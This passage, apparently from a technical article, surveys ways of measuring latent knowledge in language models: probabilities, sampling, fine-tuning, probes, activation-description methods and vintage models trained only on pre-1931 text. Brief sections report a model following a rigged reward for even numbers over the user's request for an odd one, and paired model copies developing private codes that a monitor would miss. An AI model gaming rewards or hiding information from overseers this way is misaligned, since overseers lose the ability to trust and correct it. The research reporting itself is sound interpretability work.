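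Searching for a better sentence can instead make a model seem to know more than it does, because the new wording may hint at the answer. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier research that tested whether models knew which position a person held. The pattern "x is elected y" worked better than "x has the position of y", but the word "elected" rules out jobs such as professor, so some of the improvement may have come from that hint.

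A researcher can also compare the probabilities of words without asking the model anything. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested whether this gives different results from asking. In one experiment, they gave models the text "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" and measured the probability of "wings". They then asked the same models which word was most likely to come next. In another, they compared the probability of "Every child has studied" with that of "Every child have studied", and separately asked whether each was a good sentence of English.

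Across six models, including three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the direct measurement generally did as well as the questions or better. The less a question resembled ordinary prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurement. Hu and Levy therefore warn that failing such a question is not conclusive evidence that a model hasn't learned the rule.

Probabilities also reveal partial knowledge. If changing the year from 1978 to 1998 raises the probability of "Clinton" from 0.001 to 0.05, the model has connected the year with the name, even if it would rarely write "Clinton" in either case. But a high probability on its own may only mean that a name is common. Companies also often withhold the probabilities this method requires. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide them for those models.

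Wu and colleagues also have the model predict what comes next, but without putting the question into words. To test whether a model knows when Einstein was born, they give it a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and check whether it continues with 1879. The model has to infer the question from the examples, and one may not be enough. After "Albert Einstein 1879, Peter Grünberg", Llama 2 7B continued with 2007, the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize, so it had probably answered a different question about him. When the list included three more scientists and their years of birth, it correctly gave 1939.

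Across four models, this method extracted 61 percent of the facts, compared with 45 percent for prompts written by people. When the models only had to rank the right answer above 99 others, they succeeded for 78 percent of the facts with this method and 71 percent with the human-written prompts. Models therefore often ranked the right answer first without writing it, although ranking is also easier because a model can rule out some options without knowing the fact. The examples in the list also weaken the test by revealing what kind of answer to expect. A list of twentieth-century physicists makes a birth year of 1879 more likely than 1679, even if the model has never encountered the name. A fair test therefore needs wrong answers from the same period.

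Wu and colleagues also found that they could extract fewer facts from models once the models had been trained to follow instructions. This is another reason to use base models when testing what models learn from predicting the next word.

### Sampling a thousand times

Researchers sometimes have to sample answers because they don't have access to the model's probabilities. They may also have to sample when the model needs to write out its reasoning before answering. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it, which researchers can't read directly from the model.

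If an answer has probability p on each try, the chance that it appears at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model gives an answer with probability 0.001, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. It takes about 3,000 tries to raise that chance to 95 percent.

Suppose the answer never appears in 1,000 tries. If its probability were 0.3 percent, the chance of this would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. We can therefore be 95 percent confident that the probability is below about 0.3 percent, but not that it is zero. This bound applies only to the prompt and sampling settings used. A common setting restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90 percent, so an answer that begins with a token outside that set can never appear.

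A model's correct answers need to be compared with equally plausible wrong ones. Imagine that we ask a model 1,000 times who was mayor of a small town in 1998, and it gives the right name six times. If it also names five other politicians from the town about six times each, it has learned who was active there, but not who was mayor. If it never names any of the five, the evidence that it knows who was mayor is much stronger. If all six names were equally likely, the chance that six answers naming one of these politicians would all name the mayor would be (1/6)⁶, or about 1 in 47,000. Researchers have to choose the wrong names before they look at the model's answers.

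A model's failure to give a particular answer to an open-ended question is especially poor evidence that it doesn't know that answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports how 105 language models responded when asked to name a member of a category. Only 3 of 828 answers to "a fruit" were "orange", although 14 percent of people give it as their first answer. Most of the models have almost certainly learned that an orange is a fruit.

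Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, tried to estimate how many answers a model could give but has not yet given. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times, with the same request, to list 20 mathematical theorems. They discarded names they could not find in reference sources such as Wikipedia, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how many theorems had come up once, twice and so on.

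Ecologists use such counts to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all. Let n₁ be the number of theorems that came up once, n₂ the number that came up twice, and so on. The classic estimate of how many new ones will appear in a second sample of the same size is

n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + …

Suppose 50 theorems appear once in the sample (n₁), 20 appear twice (n₂), 8 appear three times (n₃), and none appears more often. We should then expect 50 − 20 + 8 = 38 new theorems in a second sample of the same size. If the second sample is t times as large, the formula multiplies n₁ by t, n₂ by t² and n₃ by t³, so small errors in the counts grow quickly as t increases. Li and colleagues used a version that reduces these weights.

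GPT-3.5 listed more theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). Across several kinds of task, the models typically produced only 20 to 50 percent of their estimated totals.

To check the method, Li and colleagues hid part of each model's answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were accurate when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the rest. But the published totals extrapolate to a sample a hundred times as large, and nobody has checked the method at that scale. The totals also depend on how varied a model's lists are. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters had an estimated total of 1,331 theorems, while the far more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 201. Claude could almost certainly state many more than 201 if someone asked for them by name. The method therefore estimates how many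 theorems one prompt would eventually produce, which can be far fewer than the model could state. It also cannot count answers that a model encodes but never produces.

### Fine-tuning without teaching the answer

If no prompt works, researchers can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on examples of the task. Gwern thought fine-tuning both gave GPT-2 information it lacked and kept it on one task, as a good prompt would. A test for existing knowledge has to rule out the first effect, because fine-tuning can teach the model the answer. For example, post-training examples with altered years led OLMo 2 to give the current year as 2223.

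For facts, the main control is to test the model on facts that the training examples neither contain nor imply. Suppose a model trains on questions about the presidents of France and Brazil, and then correctly names US presidents whom it had previously got wrong. It cannot have inferred the US names from examples about other countries. The training must have brought out names the model had already learned.

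This control doesn't work for addition, because a model can learn a method from examples and then apply it to new sums. Researchers can instead give the same examples to an untrained network of the same design. If that network learns to add as quickly as the original model, the examples were enough to teach the skill. They can also fine-tune the original model on a made-up operation that is about as hard as addition. If the model learns addition from ten examples but needs thousands for the made-up operation, it probably already had most of what it needed to add before fine-tuning, though perhaps not the whole method.

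The test should also include questions whose answers the model could not have learned from its training text, such as who won an election held after that text ends. If fine-tuning raises the model's accuracy on these questions above what plausible guessing would achieve, the fine-tuning examples or the questions contain a hint.

Failed fine-tuning is stronger evidence that a model lacks knowledge than a failed prompt is, because training tries many small changes that no person would think of. It still isn't proof, since the researchers may have used too few examples or trained for too short a time.

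### A test for office-holders

We could combine these methods to test whether a base model knows who held an office in a given year. We could start with 40 offices and choose three years for each, with a different person in office each time. For the US presidency, we might use Carter in 1978, Reagan in 1985 and Clinton in 1998. Years in which the office changed hands would be ambiguous. Shared surnames can also make a model seem to know more than it does, as "Bush" did for NoLBERT.

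This gives 120 facts. A program that ignores the year and always gives the same name for an office gets at most one of the three facts about that office right, or 40 in total (33 percent). On TempLAMA, the same strategy would have scored about 71 percent. A program that chooses at random among the three right names would also average 40, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 60 right answers would be far more than either program would be expected to get.

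The most famous holder of each office serves as a decoy. We can find a particular model's decoy by leaving out the year and seeing which name it ranks first after "The president of the United States was". If that name is Clinton, 1998 is the easy year, and the model has to rank a different name first to get 1978 and 1985 right. Models can strongly favor one answer. In *The One-Word Census*, 95 percent of the models' answers for a tree were "oak", compared with 31 percent of people's first answers.

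A model might also have learned only that the name Clinton goes with the 1990s. Researchers can check for this by asking about two offices that the same person held. Clinton was governor of Arkansas in 1985 and president in 1998. A model that relies on the decade will name him for both offices in 1998, although Mike Huckabee was governor then.

Each question needs several wordings. One could put the year first, another could put it last, a third could be a bare list of other offices, years and names, and a fourth could replace 1998 with "the year *Titanic* won its Oscars". No wording should narrow down the answer, as "elected" did. A fifth version could add an irrelevant sentence about the decoy. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding a red herring to the problems in a graduate economics exam reduced the accuracy of 38 models from 55.2 to 43.6 percent. The models' answers were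 as stable over five rounds of asking as they were without the red herring, so repeating a question would not have exposed the mistake.

For scoring, it is not enough to count right answers. The table shows invented probabilities for two models.

| Model and year in the prompt | P(Clinton) | P(Carter) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 1998 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 |
| Model A, 1978 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |
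| Model B, 1998 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Model B, 1978 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |

Both models prefer Clinton in both years, so each gets one answer right and one wrong. But the year affects only model A. A suitable score is the change in the logarithm of the ratio:

year effect = log₂(ratio in 1998) − log₂(ratio in 1978)

For model A this is log₂ 30 − log₂ 2 = 3.9 bits, and for model B it is zero. Clinton's fame raises both ratios equally, so it cancels out. The test should therefore report both how often the right name comes first and how large the year effect is. Model A would score poorly on the first and well on the second, meaning that it has learned something about who was president when, but not enough to rank the right name above its usual answer.

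As a last check, we can shuffle the years among the questions for each office and recalculate the scores. If the design is correct, the average year effect should then be close to zero.

### Right once or right every time

With five wordings and four tries at each, the model gets 20 tries at every fact. A program that chooses at random among the three holders has a 99.97 percent chance of being right at least once, so a best-case score means little unless it is compared with the score expected from guessing. The program's chance of being right all 20 times is less than one in a billion, so luck can hardly explain a perfect record. But a model that knows the fact can still fall short of a perfect record by giving one wrong answer.

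*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured both kinds of performance in current models. The researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in total, that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would be right at least once in 16 tries at a group, with four tries per question, and how often it would be right all 16 times.

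The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and their at-least-once score was 100 percent. But on average they were right on all 16 tries for only 86 percent of groups. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92 percent. Small differences between models on a single try became large when they had to be right on all 16. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

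If errors occurred independently on 3 percent of tries, a model would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. The actual figure was 86 percent, so errors clustered on particular questions. They clustered much less by ability. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 percent of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four variants. A model that lacked the ability should usually have failed the other variants too. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. Failing a single question was therefore weak evidence of a missing ability, even for the best models of 2026.

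Models look less reliable on the benchmark than they would on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Problems with seeing images account for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so most of the errors have little to do with stored facts or reasoning. People answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly on a single try.

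As with Web of Lies, allowing more reasoning helped models use abilities they already had. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it raised the share of groups with 16 right answers from 35 to 68 percent, while the at-least-once score stayed close to 100 percent. The at-least-once score is more relevant to what a model learned in training, as long as luck and hints have been ruled out, while the share of groups with 16 right answers is more relevant to someone who needs to depend on the answer.

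In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model responded to a more familiar version of the question. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a riddle even though the researchers had changed the condition that the solution depends on. Naming Clinton as president in 1978 would be the same kind of mistake.

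## Testing for knowledge inside the network

A model that gives the textbook answer to an altered riddle may still have worked out the right answer in its activations. Researchers can't tell from its answers, so they train probes to read the activations directly.

### A probe from start to finish

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested whether Qwen3-0.6B, a small post-trained model, can tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. They worked in four steps:

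1. Choose labelled examples. They took 600 logic problems, made by writing 30 argument structures about 20 topics each. They paired every problem with its true conclusion and with a false one that differed by a single change, such as an added "not". This gave 1,200 examples with known labels.
2. Record activations. They asked the model whether each conclusion followed, and saved one layer's activations at the token where the model answers.
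3. Fit the probe. It computes score = w · h + b, where h is the saved vector, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting chooses w and b so that valid conclusions get high scores and invalid ones get low scores. The researchers used 29 of the 30 structures for this, and chose the layer using only those 29.
4. Test the probe on the structure left out, then repeat until every structure has had its turn.

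The probe scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one about 96 percent of the time. The model itself answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so it was right exactly half the time.

### How a probe can mislead

A probe has a weight for every number in the vector, often thousands of them, so it may learn the task from its own training examples. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random. Suppose a probe predicts a politician's party from sentences about that politician. We could toss a coin for each politician, use the outcome as the label in every sentence about them, and train a second probe on those labels. If the second probe does nearly as well on new sentences about the same people, the first may have memorised who belongs to which party. Villuri and colleagues shuffled the labels within each structure, and at most one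 shuffle in a thousand gave a result as good as the real labels did.

A probe might also calculate the answer itself from traces of the text in the activations. The Othello researchers ruled this out by trying the same kind of probe on an untrained network, where it did much worse even though the activations also preserve such traces.

A probe may also respond to something that only correlates with the label. For example, a probe for whether Clinton was president might respond to any text about the 1990s. Testing on whole categories left out of the probe's training exposes many such shortcuts, but not those that work in every category. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and left only the conclusion, a probe still ranked 82 percent of pairs correctly, because a false conclusion often sounds implausible whatever the premises are. Their best evidence against this shortcut comes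 from false conclusions that kept the same words but swapped who did what. On these, the probe ranked 92 percent of pairs correctly with the premises and 59 percent without them.

Finally, the model may never use the information the probe reads. Testing this requires a causal intervention, such as changing the activations that represent a disc's colour in the Othello network, or copying the state for one year into a prompt about another. If the output doesn't change, the model may still be using another copy of the information, so a failed intervention proves less than a successful one. Villuri and colleagues did not change any activations, so their probe shows only that the information was available.

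They did find that most of it reached the output. The model gave YES a higher probability than NO every time, but usually by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by that margin put 89 percent of pairs in the right order. Model A in the test for office-holders behaved similarly, preferring Clinton in both years but less strongly in 1978. When the researchers required a larger margin before counting an answer as YES, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. In versions of the model with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about one percentage point. The small base model had the same bias towards YES, so post-training did not create it.

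A probe should therefore have to beat the model's own probabilities before anyone describes the knowledge as hidden.

### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made this comparison for facts. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

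K depends on how the answers are scored. An external score can use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

The researchers tested the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about whom someone had married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which record label represented a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade the sampled answers. They used three external scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model judges the answer correct when asked. The internal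 score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three of Gemma's four scores for each answer.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
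| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so K is 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call full knowledge. But its highest score is 0.465, so if it were used as a yes-or-no test with the usual cutoff of 0.5, it would have rejected every answer.

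The probe had a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its relative advantage over the best external score was 14 percent for Llama, 48 percent for Mistral and 57 percent for Gemma, an average of 40 percent. If the best external score ordered half the pairs correctly, for example, a 40 percent advantage would mean that the probe ordered 70 percent correctly. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, which used 200 samples per question, the advantage was 12.5 percent.

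For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the right answer was added to those samples, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9 percent of all questions. Repeated sampling would have missed these facts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32 percent if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

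### How much of the gap comes from the probe?

The 9 percent is too high to be luck. The three models produced about 315,000 different answers to the questions about spouses, more than 200 per question, so a random ranking would almost never put the right one first.

The probe also hadn't simply memorised useful facts. The researchers kept the people and companies in its training questions separate from those in the test. They also trained classifiers on only the words of the questions and answers. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these classifiers were 49 to 51 percent accurate, compared with 64 percent for a probe on Qwen3-32B's activations.

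The comparison still favours the probe, because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores were not. Gekhman and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, since a better internal score might find more knowledge. But a better external score, perhaps a trained combination of the three they used, would narrow the gap. Asking the model to judge answers already helped a great deal, especially with Llama. Moving the threshold, which fixed Qwen3-0.6B's answers, would make no difference here because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

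The added answers might also stand out because of their wording, since they came from a database and every right answer in the probe's training matched the database's wording exactly. The word-based classifiers should have detected an obvious difference in style, but a more direct check would be to add a wrong name from the same database to each question and count how often the probe ranks it first.

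Related experiments support parts of the result without repeating it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that, in two families of models, probes trained to pick the right option were more accurate than the models' own answers. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's activations usually did about as well as probes on the model's own, partly because models tend to get the same questions right. On factual questions where two models differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 percent, but there was no such advantage in mathematics. This suggests that a model's activations contain some information about its own recall of facts, in addition to information about how hard the question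 is.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that needs no trained probe. The test gives the model only the first token of the right answer and checks whether the model can finish it. As a control, it also tries the first tokens of equally probable wrong answers of the same type. The control is essential because a model that completes "Jimmy" with "Carter" may know only that the two names go together.

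The three main models that Gekhman and colleagues tested had all been through post-training. The researchers suggest that post-training may concentrate probability on one answer and make other plausible answers very rare. We therefore can't infer from their result how much knowledge a base model would leave unexpressed.

### When people cannot check the labels

Training a probe requires labels, and people can correctly label only what they can check. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center named this problem eliciting latent knowledge. In one example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears on the screen. The system may have information about the tampering that the people watching lack. We could use people's labels to train a probe that answers from the system's activations whether the diamond is safe. But a probe that predicts what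 people would believe from the screen would fit those labels as well as one that reports the system's own information about the diamond. The two probes give different answers only when the screen misleads people, and people would label those cases incorrectly.

### Searching without labels

In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed a way to avoid labels, called contrast-consistent search. It starts from pairs of texts such as "Was Clinton president in 1998? Yes" and "Was Clinton president in 1998? No". A probe reads the activations for each text and gives a probability that the text is true. Whatever the right answer is, the two probabilities should add up to 1, so training minimises

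loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises indecision: 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 cost only 0.01. Before training, the researchers adjust the activations to remove the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No", which the probe might otherwise learn instead.

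The hope was that few features other than truth would behave this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions does. Take the feature "the year in the question is even". For a question about 1998, let p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0. For a question about 1997, let p(yes) = 0 and p(no) = 1. The loss is then

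- for 1998: [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0
- for 1997: [0 − (1 − 1)]² + 0² = 0

A probe that detects even years would therefore get a perfect score without any information about who was president.

The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. With ordinary prompts about film reviews, contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods distinguished positive reviews from negative ones using the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. The two simpler methods instead separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", as did many runs of contrast-consistent search.

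Real texts rarely contain anything so artificial, but they do contain opinions. When the prompts included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random, all three methods found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described only how Alice tended to classify topics, and almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search learned her opinion on the affected examples.

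The activations still encoded the sentiment of the reviews, but the methods picked out whichever feature was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect other consistency-based methods to have the same problem, because a language model also represents what other people believe. In a text about the 1948 election, for example, the belief that Dewey won is as consistent as the fact that Truman won.

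### Turning activations into sentences

More recent methods train a language model to describe activations in words. In *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), the model learns to answer open-ended questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues extended this in *Activation Oracles* (2025) by training on about a million examples of several kinds, such as questions about a model's instructions and tasks that involve guessing the text just before or after the recorded activations. To question the trained model, they insert another model's activations at placeholder tokens and add a question.

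The hardest test of such a method uses facts that are not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on six invented facts about each of 100 fictional people, then recorded the models' activations as they read only "My name is" and a person's name. They trained the oracles on activations from the original models, which had not been trained on these facts. When asked questions such as what the person's favourite food was, the oracles for the open models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent without oracle training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35 percent of the time. The open models did far better when asked directly, answering over 80 percent of open-ended questions correctly. The oracles often gave wrong answers without expressing doubt.

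Easier tests can make these methods look better than they are. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier test with questions about facts such as a country's currency. A trained Llama model with access to activations answered 64 percent correctly, as did an ordinary Llama model that saw only the original text. The researchers could also reconstruct much of the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were often about as accurate. If an oracle names Clinton after reading activations from a sentence about 1998, it may have recovered the year and supplied the name from its own knowledge.

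Researchers at Anthropic found a way to train without questions or known answers, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model turns an activation vector h into a short text, and another copy tries to recover the vector from that text. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

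loss = ‖h − reconstruction(description(h))‖²

Both copies first train on summaries so that the descriptions are readable from the start. The reconstructions eventually accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them or translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. They also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behavior. In one prompt, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions gave a reward for even ones, and the model almost always chose an even number. The researchers edited the description of its activations to say that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and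 added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations.

In another case, Claude had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method, which traced the features that influenced its output, supported this.

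Even so, many of the descriptions' claims about the text were false. Claims about its general subject were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. With a publicly released version of the method, the reconstruction got worse for only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. The true share may be higher because the test can miss information that is present, but most of the reconstruction evidently came from the general subject of the text.

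In experiments with artificial text, the two copies also developed private codes. The describer might write "Carter" whenever the activations concern Clinton, and the reconstructor might learn to read it as "Clinton". Translating the description into French would not expose this, because "Carter" would stay the same. Dingeto therefore gave the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor. The false wording then lost most of its effect on the reconstruction, while true claims kept theirs. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does.

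One proposed improvement is to predict the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single vector (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*). In three model families, this limited the growth of false claims during training. Dingeto instead trained the model under study, a small one, to keep chosen information easy to read. An ordinary probe could then check the descriptions. It scored true claims above false ones 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without the extra training.

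## Models trained only on old text

Prompts and probes can show that a model has a piece of information, but not how the model got it. If a model was trained on the web, its training data may contain the answer to almost any question, and nobody can search trillions of tokens for every possible wording. One solution is to train a model only on text written before a certain date. It can't have memorised anything written later, so if it does well on later material, it must have generalised from the older text.

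Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call these "vintage" language models, a phrase they take from the AI researcher Owain Evans. Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 is a poor substitute because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the knowledge is only indirectly relevant to the question. For example, a modern model asked which American governors have a promising future might pick Franklin Roosevelt without ever mentioning that he became president.

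Several groups have built such models, some to test forecasts without the risk that the model has already read the outcome. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists others. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and the Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913*, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913.

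### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues released talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters, in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works published by the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a second model on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computation. Differences between the two models should therefore come mainly from their training text.

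On average, talkie did worse than the other model on standard tests. But some questions were about things that did not exist in 1930, and removing those roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly in language understanding and numeracy. Newspapers and journals from before 1931 are full of prices, dates and measurements, so the numeracy result fits Fu and colleagues' finding that a network learns about numbers mostly from their ordinary uses.

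Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes partly from a different mix of subjects and partly from bad transcription. Software transcribed every page from a scan, and in talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* it turned "Emerald City" into "Emerald Cit4". In a controlled experiment, models trained on machine transcriptions achieved 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent.

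Luo and colleagues compared several base models on school science questions (ARC-Easy) and on choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag). A model that guessed at random would score about 25 percent on either test.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Science | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 32% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 36% |
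| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | web, up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 66% |

The historical models with later cutoffs are also larger, so we can't tell from the table how much the date matters. But the table does show that talkie is only about as good as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. When a vintage model fails a hard test, it is most likely because the model is weak.

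Training on only old text did not make talkie an expert on its own period either. *Chronologic* (2026) tested whether models can write in the style of a particular decade. Talkie did better than an ordinary GPT-4.1 but worse than OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which were trained on far more text. *Chronologic* points out that a cutoff does not ensure that a model learns how the decades before it differ, and that much of talkie's training text probably comes from the last few decades before its cutoff.

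### Programs, ciphers and future events

A vintage model is most useful for testing skills that did not exist at its cutoff. Levine and colleagues tested pairs of vintage and modern models of different sizes on HumanEval, a set of problems in Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. The prompt included a few other Python functions as examples, and each model got 100 attempts at every problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than their modern counterparts, though the share rose slowly with model size. All the vintage models' correct programs were either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a slightly altered copy of an example.

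In one problem, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. Here talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed one character, so that the code subtracted 5 instead of adding it. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

Talkie is very unlikely to have memorized the answer, but it may have found it by luck. The copied line contains three plus or minus signs, and flipping the right one solves the problem. A program that copied the line and flipped one sign at random would be right a third of the time, so it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Knowing how often talkie flipped the right sign and how often it flipped one of the other two would be more informative than knowing that it succeeded at least once.

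Levine and colleagues also calculated talkie's loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They divided each loss by the length of the text in bytes (roughly, letters) to measure how surprising the text was to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated from 1700 to 2025. For the historical models, surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, while for the modern Llama 3.1 8B it changed comparatively little over time.

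These curves confirm that the cutoffs had an effect, but they are a poor measure of forecasting. A model trained on text up to 1930 will assign a low probability to a description that contains the word "transistor", even if the event was foreseeable. A better test would compare the probabilities of two descriptions made of the same words, such as "In 1932 Franklin Roosevelt defeated Herbert Hoover" and "In 1932 Herbert Hoover defeated Franklin Roosevelt". Both men were well known in 1930, so unfamiliar vocabulary could not explain a higher probability for the first sentence. Either the model had learned something that helped it forecast the election, or its training text included the result.

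### How later facts get in

Later text can still get into a vintage model's training data. Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as free of contamination by construction, but they also publish a counterexample. Asked who was president in 1936 and which important laws he had signed, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and gave his term as 1933 to 1937. A model trained only on text up to 1930 might have guessed the name, since Roosevelt was then governor of New York. But talkie also listed the National Recovery Act of 1933 and the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which it could not have guessed. It also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

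Even a little modern text can cause this. If one token in 100,000 dated from after 1930, talkie's training text would contain 2.6 million such tokens, or about 26 books of 100,000 tokens each. Some documents have the wrong date in the library's records, and some old books have a modern introduction or footnotes. The newest transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it uses AI models that sometimes insert modern facts. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

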